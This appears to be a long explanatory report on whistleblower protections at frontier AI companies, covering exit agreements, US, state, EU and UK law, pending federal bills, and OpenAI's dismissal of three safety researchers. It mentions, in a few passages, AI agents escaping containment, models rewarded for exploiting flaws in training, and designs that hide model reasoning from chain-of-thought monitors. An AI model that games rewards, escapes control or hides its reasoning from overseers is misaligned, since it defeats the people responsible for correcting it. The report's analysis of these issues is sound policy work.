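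Former staff's ability to sell their shares is less certain. When Vox asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would exclude former staff from share sales, a spokesperson said that they had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson said the company did not expect this to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't. Anyone leaving a private AI company should check whether they will be able to sell their shares as well as whether they will keep them.

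Anthropic went further in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing not to use any non-disparagement clause that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

Less is known about exit contracts at the other companies. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so their staff can sell vested shares without the company's help, and OpenAI's threat about tender offers would not work there. Meta has nevertheless enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, an emergency arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir because of the severance agreement she had signed in 2017.

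Even where companies have dropped non-disparagement clauses, confidentiality agreements still prevent a lot of criticism. Barnes thought these agreements did more to silence staff than the clauses did, because the most useful criticism usually depends on something the critic saw at work. She also pointed to informal pressure, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also keep quiet because they want people to see them as neutral experts.

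### What the law forbids companies to put in a contract

Several US rules restrict these terms, but each protects only certain disclosures. The best known is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Under this rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC directly about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

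The SEC rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, according to Whistleblower Network News. Some lawyers argue that the SEC exceeded its authority by writing such a broad rule, but National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected this argument.

Many safety concerns have nothing to do with securities. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a test before releasing a model may have a securities violation to report if the company told investors that it tests every model before release, but probably not if it never mentioned testing to them. The rule also leaves companies free to stop her from talking to journalists.

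In July 2024, after filing a formal complaint, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair to ask for an investigation. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

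The following month, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower laws, asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. That answer would show whether the consent requirement had stopped anyone.

The SEC has not announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or it may have lost interest. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) observed that the agency had started giving these cases less priority.

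The SEC still brings cases over agreements that could deter whistleblowers. In May 2026, it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over severance agreements that about 148 people had signed (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026). The agreements expressly allowed them to help government investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC treated this as a violation even though it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the clause or anyone had stayed silent because of it. OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled any equity would therefore not have been enough on its own.

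Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that the fine was $1,000 per contract, well below many earlier penalties. At that rate, 500 agreements would have cost OpenAI $500,000, about a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. A company that considered only the fine might decide that the clauses were worth the penalty.

The National Labor Relations Board protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In its 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, the board ruled that employers may not even offer severance agreements that make staff broadly give up this right, and it objected to sweeping confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. But the decision generally does not cover managers, whom the underlying law excludes, and it may not cover a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, which is not obviously about working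 conditions. Companies can still protect trade secrets and forbid defamation. The board also often reverses its earlier decisions when its majority changes.

Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, where the Silenced No More Act has been in force since 2022. Under the act, an employer may not use an exit agreement to stop someone from discussing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. If the agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, it must state this exception. The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, a requirement that OpenAI's seven-day deadline could have narrowly met. Companies may still protect trade secrets and keep the amount of a settlement confidential. The act does not protect employees who want to discuss conduct that is dangerous but legal.

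Courts also limit these agreements. Bloomberg Law's *States Act to Curb Employer Overuse of Non-Disclosure Agreements* explains that judges look at whether the information is actually confidential, and may not protect it if it is old or already public. Barnes's lawyers told her that OpenAI's whole agreement was probably unenforceable. These limits help employees who can afford a lawyer and a long dispute, but most people will avoid saying anything that might start one.

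### What happens when governments restrict NDAs

Researchers could study this because three states, beginning in 2019, passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr compared workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor before and after the laws, across industries that used NDAs to different degrees. If NDAs had been suppressing criticism, the laws should have had more effect in industries where NDAs were common.

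Average ratings fell by about 5%, which would lower a 3.5-star company to about 3.3. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) cites early results suggesting that one-star reviews became 16% more likely, so a rate of 10 in 100 would rise to between 11 and 12, and that workers wrote 8% more about the disadvantages of their jobs. Workers also filed more complaints with federal agencies and became less likely to hide details about themselves when they criticised an employer.

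These modest effects show that NDAs had kept information from the public, but not exactly how much, because the laws also strengthened protection from retaliation. Reviews of bosses and working hours also differ from warnings about AI, many of which involve nothing unlawful.

Other research found effects beyond Glassdoor. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the press published more stories about affected companies after states weakened NDAs. The stories were also more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to them, so investors seem to have learned something new. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved too, which suggests that companies fix some problems when they can no longer hide them.

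Restricting NDAs can also have bad side effects. Chen, Ma and Zhang studied about 85,000 startups and found that those in states with these restrictions hired roughly 10% fewer junior women a year, apparently because the startups feared harassment lawsuits. They also promoted more women. AI companies might similarly respond by hiring fewer outspoken safety researchers, or by telling fewer people about alarming test results. Outsiders would find either response very hard to detect.

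### The case for confidentiality

Companies' case for confidentiality is strongest for technical secrets, because publishing a new training method to show that it is dangerous also teaches it to less careful competitors. Staff also need to discuss half-finished ideas and bad test results without worrying about being quoted, and a company that could not keep these discussions private might write less down.

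Non-disparagement clauses are easiest to defend when they help settle a real dispute. Suppose a company dismisses a manager after several colleagues complain about her, and she believes it did so to silence her. If she tells her story publicly, the company may be unable to reply without exposing the people who complained, and if the company tells its side, she may struggle to find another job. A mutual clause lets both move on, and agreeing to it may get her more money than she could win in court.

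Banning confidential settlements can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (2024) found that after states introduced such bans, workers filed more claims in federal court, but slightly fewer cases ended in a settlement. Fewer settlements hurt workers who would have preferred a guaranteed payment, although they help those who win at trial.

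None of this justifies putting the same clause in every departing employee's exit papers. Most of OpenAI's former employees had no dispute to settle. The company offered them only equity they had already earned, and did not promise in return not to criticise them.

Even a mutual clause can keep important information from the public if it binds someone senior. Piper wrote that OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses covered Ilya Sutskever and probably also the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. These people are unusually well placed to compare how the two companies treat safety. Sutskever did criticise Altman in a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit, but the public should not have to wait for someone to sue. A fair settlement could keep the personal dispute private while leaving both sides free to talk about dangers to other people.

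### A narrower clause

A company could protect its secrets without silencing safety criticism. In plain words, its contract might read:

> You must keep the items on the attached list secret: model weights, source code, the technical details of our training methods, unfixed security flaws, and private information about customers and colleagues. You may criticise us, and you may tell anyone that you signed this agreement and what it requires. If you believe our work endangers people, you may give a government body or your own lawyer any information they need to judge the danger, including items on the list, without asking or telling us. You may also describe the danger publicly if you leave those items out. We will never reduce your vested equity or shut you out of a share sale for what you say or for refusing to sign something.

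The main change is that the contract lists what is secret instead of treating everything an employee learns at work as confidential. The engineer could say publicly that the company had launched an agent without a test its own rules required, but she could not publish instructions for making the agent evade its monitors. The company could still sue her for defamation if she made false accusations.

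The company should also limit any claim for breaking the agreement to the harm caused by revealing a listed secret, so that she doesn't risk unlimited damages over a blog post. And it should show her the whole agreement before she accepts the job, when she can still negotiate or go elsewhere.

Some cases would remain difficult. An employee who wanted to warn people about training like OpenAI's, which sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws, could say that the training encouraged hacking but not explain how it worked. The company might argue that even this general statement helped its rivals. An independent lawyer could review such statements in advance, with a deadline of perhaps five working days so that the company couldn't block a warning by never answering. After the deadline, the employee would be free to publish.

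The clause would also do nothing about the informal pressure Barnes described, since a company can make a critic's life unpleasant without breaking any contract. She favoured an idea from Paul Christiano in which a company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development if a model reached a particular level of capability. Employees could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to those statements.

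## What the law protects

A statute can override a contract that limits what an employee may disclose. An engineer whose NDA covers everything she learned at work may still have a legal right to report a danger to the government, and her employer may be barred from punishing her for it. Whether she is protected depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reports and which office she tells.

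The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the examples of nuclear energy in 1978 and, later, the airlines. No such law covers AI companies yet. The nearest substitute is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it may protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A Google engineer could use it to report that the company had lied to investors about safety testing, but not to report a dangerous test that the company had been truthful about.

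### How an anti-retaliation law works

An anti-retaliation law prohibits employers from punishing certain people for making certain reports to certain recipients. A worker is protected only if the law covers her, her report and its recipient. If she sends a true and urgent warning to an office that the law doesn't list, or if she is a contractor and the law covers only employees, she may lose her case before anyone considers whether she was right.

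An employee does not normally have to be right for whistleblower laws to protect her. Most of these laws require a reasonable belief, meaning that someone with her training and information could have thought the same. If she reports that nobody ran a required test, but another team had run it without recording the result, the law should still protect her. Some require only good faith, which is easier to show because it depends on whether she sincerely believed what she reported.

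The employee then has to show a link between her report and how her employer treated her, which is usually the hardest part. If she succeeds, the law determines what she can get, such as her job back, lost pay or her lawyer's fees.

### Proving why someone lost her job

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so much depends on who has to prove what. California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act both use the "contributing factor" test. The employee must show that her report more likely than not played some part in the employer's decision to punish her, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report.

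Many employment laws require a worker who says she lost her job for reporting a danger to prove that she would have kept it if she had stayed silent. Suppose an engineer loses her job a month after making such a report, and the company says it was shrinking her team. After hearing the evidence, the court thinks there is a 60% chance that her report played a part, and also a 60% chance that the company would have cut her job anyway. She would lose, because the court puts the chance that she would have kept her job at only 40%.

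Under the contributing factor test, she only has to show that her report played a part, and a 60% chance that it did is enough. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cut her job anyway, which requires much more than a 60% chance. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but if it means roughly 75%, the company loses.

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) how favourable this test is to employees. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, lost his job after complaining that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same test, and the court held that he did not have to prove that the bank intended to retaliate. In 2025, however, an appeals court threw out the jury's verdict in his favour because the trial judge had told jurors it was enough if his complaints "tended to affect"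 the bank's decision to fire him, when the law requires that they actually contributed to it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, in force since January 2026. The chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it. This clearly includes an engineer who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons, but probably not one who notices a danger while using a coding agent to build a billing system. The definition does not mention contractors or former staff.

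California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, still covers other employees. It protects them if they report that their company broke the law, including SB 53's own rules. Only risk staff are protected if they report a danger that doesn't break any rule.

The danger must also be extreme. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The harm, to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars' worth of property, must all come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

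- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users, one at a time, to harm themselves would not qualify, no matter how many of them died. Falls in share prices also don't count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

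SB 53's transparency rules apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any foundation model, as long as the company is a frontier developer. An employee worried about a smaller model therefore does not have to find out how much computing power went into it.

Covered employees can take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. A company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 makes that office responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who warned the office about a danger that broke no law might therefore not be protected.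 She would be safer using the state's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 specifically allows.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously, as long as they act in good faith. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation's status and what it has done in response. This is more than OpenAI or Anthropic promises for safety concerns in its published policy. But the law does not require the investigator to be independent of the managers involved.

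The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold it from that person, but the text doesn't require it to, so someone accusing the chief executive has reason to ask who will see the report.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written one each year that staff acknowledge. Luskin (2025) criticizes SB 53 overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes this requirement, since rights are little use to people who don't know about them.

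An employee who wins can recover her lawyer's fees. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and needs only to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order may matter more to a safety researcher than money, because a company could train and release several models before her case reaches trial. The chapter does not multiply lost pay or set a fine for retaliation, though she can combine its remedies with those of other laws. SB 53's fines are for breaking its transparency rules, and only the attorney general can seek them.

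There is little evidence yet of how well these protections work. The attorney general does not have to start publishing annual summaries of employee reports until 2027, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about escaped agents rather than retaliation. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government, which could matter to staff who work on military or intelligence projects.

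### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law for protection from retaliation. Legislators broadened that section in 2021, and it covers every industry. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law, or anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They do not need to work on risk or estimate whether the danger could kill 50 people.

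New York generally requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where workers reasonably expect someone to destroy evidence. Workers who win a retaliation claim can get their jobs back, lost pay, legal fees and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages.

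Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois has had a similar rule to New York's since 2025. Its amended Whistleblower Act protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois also has a new law on frontier models, with annual independent audits from 2028. According to Tam, Connecticut has passed a narrower law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

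The general statutes in New York and Illinois protect most employees better than SB 53 does, but most frontier AI staff work in California. An OpenAI software engineer who moved from San Francisco to the company's New York office and kept the same job would gain the right to report a danger that breaks no law.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects almost anyone who reports something they learned through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to the authorities.

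Its rule on proof is the most favourable to employees of any discussed here. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a legitimate reason.

The directive covers only breaches of certain areas of EU law. Before August 2026, a warning about an AI model qualified only if it also concerned something like product safety or privacy. Since 2 August, breaches of the AI Act have counted too. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if it is technically legal, which should help with some of the dangers that worry AI staff.

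The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. An employee could therefore argue that a badly contained test breaches the Act. Her employer might reply that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It's hard to predict who would win, especially if the company had already released an earlier version of the model.

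The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader in that it covers risks as well as breaches. Its signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include telling staff about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But the Code is voluntary, and an employee can't sue her employer for failing to promote a healthy risk culture.

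Each member state also had to write the directive into its own law, so procedures and compensation vary. Several were late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where none of this applies. UK law protects workers who raise a concern if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that raising it is in the public interest, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Workers must meet stricter conditions if they report to an official body that the government has not designated for that subject.

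### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six senators, three from each party, introduced a federal bill in May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just frontier developers. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

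LawAI, an institute that researches AI and the law, considers the protection for warnings about danger the most important part of the bill, because employees do not have to identify a broken law to qualify. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the bill over SB 53 because the bill protects more people and covers a wider range of disclosures.

The bill protects a report of a failure to respond to a danger, which is narrower than protecting a report of the danger itself. If an engineer tells a regulator about a flaw before anyone else at the company has heard of it, her employer could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be in a stronger position if she had told her manager first and kept a record of the answer.

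The federal AI whistleblower bill would let staff report to a supervisor, a colleague able to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because the bill borrows its procedure for the initial complaint from the airline whistleblower law. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill's time limit as six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, and an employee who relied on it for the initial complaint could lose her case.

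A whistleblower who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Sayidali and colleagues say the text is unclear about whether lost pay includes equity. If an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year, doubling only her salary would give her $557,000, the same amount she lost. Doubling her equity as well would give her over $1.1 million.

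The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. In particular, they could not force an employee into arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually confidentially. An employee who goes to arbitration may win compensation, but other staff and the public may never learn that the company retaliated against her.

AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes a presumption of retaliation, which the employer could rebut, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. It also proposes barring companies from retaliating through an employee's visa, and extending the bill to cover contracted evaluators, equity and reports of state-law violations. As the bill stands, an engineer who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 would also have to show a substantial and specific danger, because SB 53 is not a federal law.

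Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, its lead sponsors, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, tried to attach almost identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means only that senators could call it up later (Congressional Record, 24 June 2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

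At the beginning of December, the protections could still pass as part of the defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe lawmakers still negotiating what to add to that bill and focusing mostly on chip exports. If the protections don't pass by early January, when a new Congress begins, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which need not hurt the protections' chances, since half of their original sponsors are Democrats.

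### The other federal bills

A broader federal law could help whistleblowers or remove protection they already have. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have done some of both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, then split it into separate bills and put the rules for frontier developers in the FRONTIER Act.

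*Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) lists whistleblower protections among the FRONTIER Act's requirements. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If federalizing them had included the whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53, staff in the state could have lost their anonymous channel and monthly updates unless the federal version had similar provisions.

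That threat has since receded. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. In early December, other members of Congress put forward two more bills. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

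The December bills' effect on whistleblowers is less clear. The bills are mainly meant to get models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. A company could comply with all of that and still punish an employee who warned the testers that they had missed something. Even if the bills contain protections, "stronger" could be difficult to apply, because SB 53 is stronger than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on updates to the person who reported but much weaker on who may report. A federal law could avoid this problem by stating that it adds to employees' existing rights and takes none away.

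### One disclosure under each law

Suppose an engineer works at a company that tests whether its models can hack. She notices that the agents in these tests can reach a server shared with the rest of the company, and she believes a capable model could get from there to the internet. Neither the law nor the company's safety framework forbids this setup. Her manager listens to her concern and decides the risk is acceptable. She then tells a government office.

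This is close to what happened before the Hugging Face attack. The table assumes that she works where each law applies and reports to an office there.

| Law | Would it protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | No | She does not believe that anyone broke the law |
| California's SB 53 | Only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | She must also have reasonable cause to believe that an escape could be catastrophic |
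| New York's Labor Law | Probably | The danger is specific, and she told her employer first |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Probably | She needs only a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Unclear | She must have reasonable grounds to think that the tests breach the AI Act or defeat its purpose |
| UK employment law | Depends on the office | Not every official body is designated to receive such a warning |
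| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Her company has not misled its investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably | Her manager knew of the danger and left it in place |

Her prospects under SB 53 are uncertain even if she works on risk. The Hugging Face breach was serious but caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. She would have to argue that, before the escape, she could reasonably have expected something much worse. She might succeed, because SB 53 concerns the risk rather than the outcome. But the company's lawyers would ask how she arrived at a billion dollars, and few engineers could answer that.

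Whether an employee is protected could also depend on which office they warn. The obvious one for a technical warning is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. It should count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. But it may not qualify under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which refers to regulators and law enforcement, because it belongs to an agency that describes itself as non-regulatory. The Justice Department should qualify under both, although its lawyers would probably need the center's help to understand the warning.

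### Objections to broader protection

Companies' most serious worry is that staff will give away trade secrets. A report on a security flaw could also show thieves how to exploit it. But these laws mostly protect reports to the government or within the company, not publication. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing those reports with other parts of government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no equivalent safeguards. Adding them would address much of this worry without making it harder for staff to report concerns.

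Employees who report safety concerns may also be accused of revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity if they confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government to report a suspected *violation of law*. An engineer who warns about a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect only "lawful" acts, so her employer might argue that she broke trade secret law and therefore loses the bill's protection too. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to any disclosure that the bill protects.

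Others object that **"substantial and specific danger" is too vague** for an industry where experts disagree about nearly every risk. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. In one case, the government dismissed Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, after she told *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. A federal appeals court said in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers won her job back the following year.

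These questions are harder to answer for AI than for police patrols, because there are few past cases for estimating the likelihood of harm. They still help distinguish between warnings. "Our agents can reach the internet through this server" is specific, and an expert could check it. "We are building superintelligence too fast" may be true and far more important, but it probably isn't specific enough. A vague standard is also risky for the employee, who has to decide whether to speak before a judge has interpreted it.

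Employees could also make opportunistic claims. An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first, and her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The 90-day presumption that AIWI proposes would make this tactic more attractive, because the timing alone would be enough to start the case. Even without the presumption, a cautious company might keep a bad employee for months to avoid a lawsuit.

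However, a company that had already recorded the engineer's poor performance should be able to meet this burden, and SB 53 allows employers to discipline staff for unrelated conduct even while a temporary order is in force. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme. Experience under Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that winning is not easy even with the contributing factor test. The law professor Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage of the Labor Department's process in the law's first three years. Some of those who lost no doubt had weak cases, and many failed because the law did not cover them or their report. An employee who was only trying to save her job would face a long and expensive case that she might well lose.

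## When staff who raised concerns are dismissed

A lawsuit can force a company to show why it dismissed someone, but few disputes get that far, so colleagues and the public usually have to judge from what each side chooses to say. People are still arguing about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. The three believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

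### What the three were working on

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor an AI model's thinking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and someone who reads it can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two led a paper with Wang and other co-authors from several companies, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way.

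The following account comes from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

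Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

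Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She had also signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. Her signature is weak evidence of a motive for dismissing her, because 394 OpenAI employees signed. They included Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

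### From a press report to the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how design changes it considered secret, such as "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents.

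Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

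Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three say they weren't the source either, and that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, but a leak that alarmed a senator could also have helped their campaign, so we can't tell from their motives who leaked the information.

Each researcher gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak's account comes from a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and Balesni's comes from one quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

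| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets | The same point about Signal |
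| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI has not explained its puzzling comment about Wang. If the access was fine, OpenAI may have objected to something she did with what she read, or she may have misunderstood what OpenAI told her.

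### The letter and OpenAI's replies

Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to let in outside assessors as it had promised, to keep its models monitorable and to protect open discussion. They also mentioned a rumour among staff about a shared "board-level memo", and said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

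OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed with the letter's points on assessors and monitoring, and said that OpenAI was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports that OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

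Both sides agree that the three spoke up about safety, that they worked with outsiders, and that OpenAI cited their handling of information as the reason for dismissing them. They disagree about whether any of the three shared something confidential or went beyond what their jobs allowed, and whether their advocacy played a part in the dismissals. The public doesn't know what the further breach was, whether OpenAI ever described it to the people it accused, or whether colleagues had done similar things and kept their jobs.

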